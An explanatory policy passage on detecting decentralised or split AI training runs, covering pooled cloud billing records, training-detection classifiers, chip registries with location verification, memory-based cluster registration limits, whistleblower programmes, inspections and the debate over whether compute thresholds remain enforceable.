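The study also describes a 2023 proposal by the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim. Each provider would add up a customer's chip-hours and issue warnings when the total reached set fractions of a regulatory threshold. For the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, a warning at 10% would come after about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation.

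These warnings work well for a customer with one provider, but they can miss compute structuring, in which a customer splits a run among several providers to stay below a threshold. The term comes from the financial crime of splitting up cash deposits to avoid a report. US banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so someone might deposit $9,000 on each of five different days.

In the earlier example of 20 workers who rented from 20 companies, each company saw only 6% of the threshold, so a warning set at 10% would never trigger. A warning set at 5% would trigger at all 20 companies, but it would also flag many more ordinary customers.

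Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay by policy analyst Dean Ball, objects that tying identity checks to a compute threshold shows people exactly how to avoid them. The objection is sound if providers keep no records below the threshold. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a paper on export controls, recommends monitoring smaller customers for this reason.

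Billing records exist whether or not a run has a coordinator. But they don't cover chips that a developer owns, and one provider's records don't show compute the customer uses elsewhere.

### Pooling the records

*Governing Through the Cloud* considers a divided training run fairly easy to detect if one provider hosts all its parts. If the parts are spread across several providers, those providers would need a secure way to exchange information without exposing customers' secrets or breaking competition law.

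Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a procedure for this. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, that these providers identify their customers, and that they share records with one another or with a regulator, using customer numbers instead of names. They also assume that developers want to finish a run within about 18 months. The procedure has five steps:

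1. Each provider compares a job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines with three limits. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two as possible training.
2. The regulator collects all such jobs that belong to the same customer.
3. It adds up the compute of jobs that ran one after another.
4. It adds up the compute of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then combines both kinds.
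5. If a combined total or speed is above the legal limit, the regulator inspects the customer.

The limits in the first step have to be far below the legal threshold because the procedure is meant to find parts of a run. For a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest starting at 10²⁴. They accept the resulting false alarms because an unnecessary inspection does less harm than a missed run. They also argue that a customer can disguise a job only by adding activity to it. This can't reduce the arithmetic that training takes, so the total will still be above the limit.

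The procedure's designers acknowledge that it fails if parallel jobs exchange almost no data. They considered this unlikely for large models, partly because the experiments they knew of involved at most a billion parameters. Larger runs with infrequent exchanges, including Covenant-72B, have since succeeded, but they still move a lot of data.

The two-site run, for example, would send about 400 terabytes in each direction. Seferis and Fist would set the data limit by multiplying the model's size by the number of training steps and then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude. For this run, the product is 200,000 terabytes, and dividing it by 1,000 gives a limit of 200 terabytes. The run would exceed that limit by only a factor of two, so regulators would have to lower the limit as methods improve.

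A more basic problem is that the procedure examines one customer at a time. It can combine the accounts of a company that rents from five providers, but the 20 workers in the earlier example are different people who rent under their own names, and none of them would have a suspicious total. To find them, the regulator would have to search for data exchanges between customers, which the published procedure doesn't do. Kryś and colleagues think that data volumes and internet addresses might reveal such exchanges if providers shared this information, though participants could probably disguise the pattern. The search would be easier if all updates passed through one storage company, as they did in the Covenant-72B run.

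The method therefore works without a coordinator's help, but works best when there is a coordinator, because one that rents the chips gives the regulator a single name to search for.

### Recognising training

Providers can also try to tell from a chip's activity whether it is training a model. The 95% accuracy mentioned earlier came from cooperative users. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, have since tested a classifier against disguised jobs, and report 98.2% accuracy overall but only 43% to 87% on the hardest cases. The result depends on the monitored party being unable to falsify the readings. This is reasonable to assume if a cloud provider takes the readings from its own machines, but a company that owns its chips could tamper with the readings unless the hardware prevented it.

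Even with a classifier that is 98.2% accurate, inspectors would have many false alarms to check. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training. If a provider hosted 10,000 jobs and 100 of them were training, the classifier would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 300, so three out of four alarms would be false.

A classifier works on each machine separately, so it needs no coordinator, but it can't determine whether two jobs belong to the same model. Baker and colleagues treat classification as a supplement because it is too coarse to show whether a developer's reports are complete.

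### Chips outside the cloud

Finding chips that a developer owns requires a registry that records each chip's owner and any sale or disposal. Baker and colleagues would also check a random sample of chips, from the factory to their destruction, to confirm that their locations match the registry. Owners of small numbers of chips could be exempt. Registering the millions of chips already in use would be the hardest part, because no one has tracked them since they were sold.

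Location verification would make such checks cheaper. Several servers at known locations each send a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the servers measure the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives after four milliseconds, the message and the reply together covered at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of that server. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the delay might come from the network.

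Current chips lack this feature, and manufacturers can add it later only to models with suitable built-in software. Registries would therefore be incomplete for as long as older chips remained useful. A chip's location also doesn't show what the chip is doing, so it has to be combined with a ledger of declared uses.

Registries and location verification don't need a coordinator because they track chips instead of training runs. A registry could list every participant in an open network even if the participants did not know of one another.

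### Registering clusters by memory

Registering every chip would burden small users, so most proposals cover only clusters above a certain size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has proposed an international agreement with an unusually low limit. Countries would register and monitor every cluster faster than 16 H100s, or 15,840 TFLOP/s. The definition also covers smaller groups of machines that work together over a network, but a regulator that found one such group might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run.

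In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) used a simulation to examine this weakness for MIRI. His model suggests that sites below the proposed registration sizes could together exceed existing compute thresholds, though at a higher cost than a single cluster.

He recommends that countries also register clusters by memory, with a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory that AI chips use, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory matters because each worker in ordinary data parallelism has to hold a full copy of the model. A site with slow chips but a lot of memory can stay below a limit on computing speed and still train a large model. If there were also a memory limit, an unregistered site would have to train a smaller model or share one copy with other sites, and both options use compute less efficiently.

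MIRI has adopted the change, but its estimates of the effect on cost differ. Its April 2026 blog post *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, which summarised the research before publication, states that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. The paper, published in May, gives an increase of roughly 50% for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. Both estimate that about five times as many sites would be needed. The two cost figures may refer to different cases, but neither document explains the difference.

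Both are estimates from a model, and Rahman acknowledges that he based its main efficiency factors on experiments that trained networks with at most 16 billion parameters, using at most 16 copies. He considers the general finding robust but the exact values uncertain, especially above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Rahman expects the memory limit to have little effect on ordinary users, because a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes. But a newer server with eight B200s exceeds both limits, with 1,536 gigabytes and a combined speed of about 18,000 TFLOP/s. Every participant in the Covenant-72B run was expected to have at least that much hardware, so each would have had to register. The limits would cover an open run like this one, but they would also cover many universities and small companies unless regulators raised them as chips improved.

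### Informers and inspectors

All these records can be false or incomplete, and the people who install and operate the chips may know it. A whistleblower programme protects employees who report a violation and may pay them. The Securities and Exchange Commission runs the best-known American programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. Rahman recommends a similar programme for unauthorised training runs, and reports that the US Senate has passed a bill to create one for illegal exports of AI chips.

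Large AI projects involve many potential informants. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts exclude most of the staff who build and maintain data centres. A training run spread over many sites needs even more people for installation and repairs.

Using more sites can greatly increase the chance of discovery. Suppose each site independently has a 2% chance of being exposed, and one exposed site leads inspectors to the rest. The chance of discovery is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ for n sites, or 33% for 20 sites and 87% for 100. If a memory limit forced a developer to use five times as many sites, the added risk of discovery could matter more than the extra cost.

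But whistleblowers need to know that something is wrong. A technician who installs servers may have no idea what they will run, and a worker in an open network may assume that someone else has reported the total. Baker and colleagues expect extremely decentralised runs to involve many accomplices, but participants are accomplices only if they know about the violation. Whistleblowers also have little to expose about a public run like Covenant-72B, because its existence is already public.

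Baker and colleagues also suggest interviewing staff, who might contradict one another even if none of them wanted to report anything. Both methods would weaken if AI systems took over much of the work and fewer people were involved. A government could also restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched team.

Inspections can confirm what other evidence suggests. In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites in this way, up to 18 times a year. Inspectors can count chips and look for records that connect one site to others. If the law or a treaty gives them access, they don't need a coordinator's permission. But they need to be told where to look, and satellite images, which can help find a large data centre, are less useful for finding many small sites. Rahman recommends inspecting all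 suspected sites of a run at the same time, because a run that uses newer training methods can continue after losing some of its sites.

### Which measures work best

Rahman rated six measures against private groups and against states, assuming that governments had put them into effect.

| Measure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
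| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are his judgements, not measurements, and he works for the organisation whose proposal he is trying to improve. His ranking still seems reasonable for private groups. A registry covers chips, which every large run needs, and a whistleblower programme can start immediately. But the registry's high rating depends on location verification, which most chips in use can't provide. Limits on internet speed would work against private groups but would also slow everyone else's connections. Internet providers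 can't read encrypted traffic, and traffic volume alone is weak evidence.

None of the measures earns a high rating against a state. A government could keep chips out of its own registry, refuse inspections and punish informants. Rahman therefore wants to combine the measures with conventional intelligence work, including searches for large chip purchases.

### Combining independent layers

Baker and colleagues describe a more systematic way to combine evidence, using six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies. Each layer should be able to both verify declared work and check for undeclared work, so that the others can still do this if one fails.

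A developer that wants to hide compute will choose the method with the lowest risk of discovery. Suppose an auditor has a 99% chance of detecting false records, a 90% chance of detecting undeclared work at known sites, and a 30% chance of detecting unknown sites. The developer would use an unknown site, so the auditor would have only about a 30% chance of catching it. Improving the detection of false records from 99% to 99.9% would not change this. Adding a second, independent method of finding unknown sites, also with a 30% chance of success, would raise the probability of detection to 51%, and a third such method would raise it to 66%.

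This calculation depends on how independent the checks are. If inspectors choose their sites from the registry, they won't find chips that the registry has missed, so the two checks together are little better than one. A whistleblower who has never seen the registry adds much more. Baker and colleagues also note that people can expose attempts to defeat the technical layers, such as tampering with a chip.

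Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every problem they identified, but they expect that developers could circumvent the technical layers (chip features, taps and sensors) until research has made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. For the next few years, evidence that reports are complete would therefore have to come mostly from cloud records, registries, whistleblowers and interviews.

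### Do compute thresholds still have a future?

In an essay written after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill in 2024, Ball argues that compute thresholds are becoming less effective. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more companies, but raising it exempts smaller models that have become just as capable. Splitting a training run among data centres makes it even harder for the state to see how much compute a developer uses. Ball was unsure whether such training would work across different companies' data centres or different types of chip. Later runs have removed much of that doubt, which strengthens his argument.

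Kryś and colleagues agree that compute structuring has become easier, but think compute is still valuable for regulation. Training with infrequent exchanges changes where the chips can be, but a developer still needs as many of them as before, so export controls and other limits on access to chips remain useful. Rahman considers current rules insufficient against determined evasion, but believes that chip tracking, whistleblower programmes, inspections and intelligence together could restore oversight.

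Ball and the others disagree mainly about whether regulators can track the chips themselves. His criticism is strongest against rules that examine one customer or one data centre at a time, because a developer can divide its work until each part looks small. Dividing the work doesn't reduce the number of chips, so a nearly complete registry would still show them, as long as large runs continue to need specialised chips from a few manufacturers.

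The assumption that large training runs need data-centre chips is mostly true for now. Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run, but participants needed expensive data-centre chips. The assumption is weaker for reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 accepted consumer graphics cards for generating answers, and a registry of AI chips would not list those cards. Baker and colleagues concede that training on thousands of consumer devices would undermine the verification layers that depend on chips.

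The assumption may also not last. *Hardware-Level Governance* warns that a few companies may make nearly all advanced chips for only about as long as it takes to develop the most secure controls. Better chips and algorithms will also let smaller, less visible clusters reach any given capability. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that regulators can enforce a fixed limit indefinitely, and see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while society prepares for wider access to them.

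*Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, a 2024 position paper by Long, disagrees with the others about how dangerous decentralised training is. Long expects it to change the risks of frontier AI significantly, through new forms of governance and possibly unprecedented scale, and argues that it reduces them. Kryś and colleagues see some merit in this, since collectively owned models could prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but they take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall.

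Long's conclusion depends on whether a model under shared control is safer than one controlled by a single company, even if nobody can switch the shared model off. It could be right whether or not regulators can find all the compute. If shared control is safer, regulators might reasonably accept less complete records from open networks. That would not justify leniency towards a company that secretly splits a run among several providers, because the company would still control the model alone.
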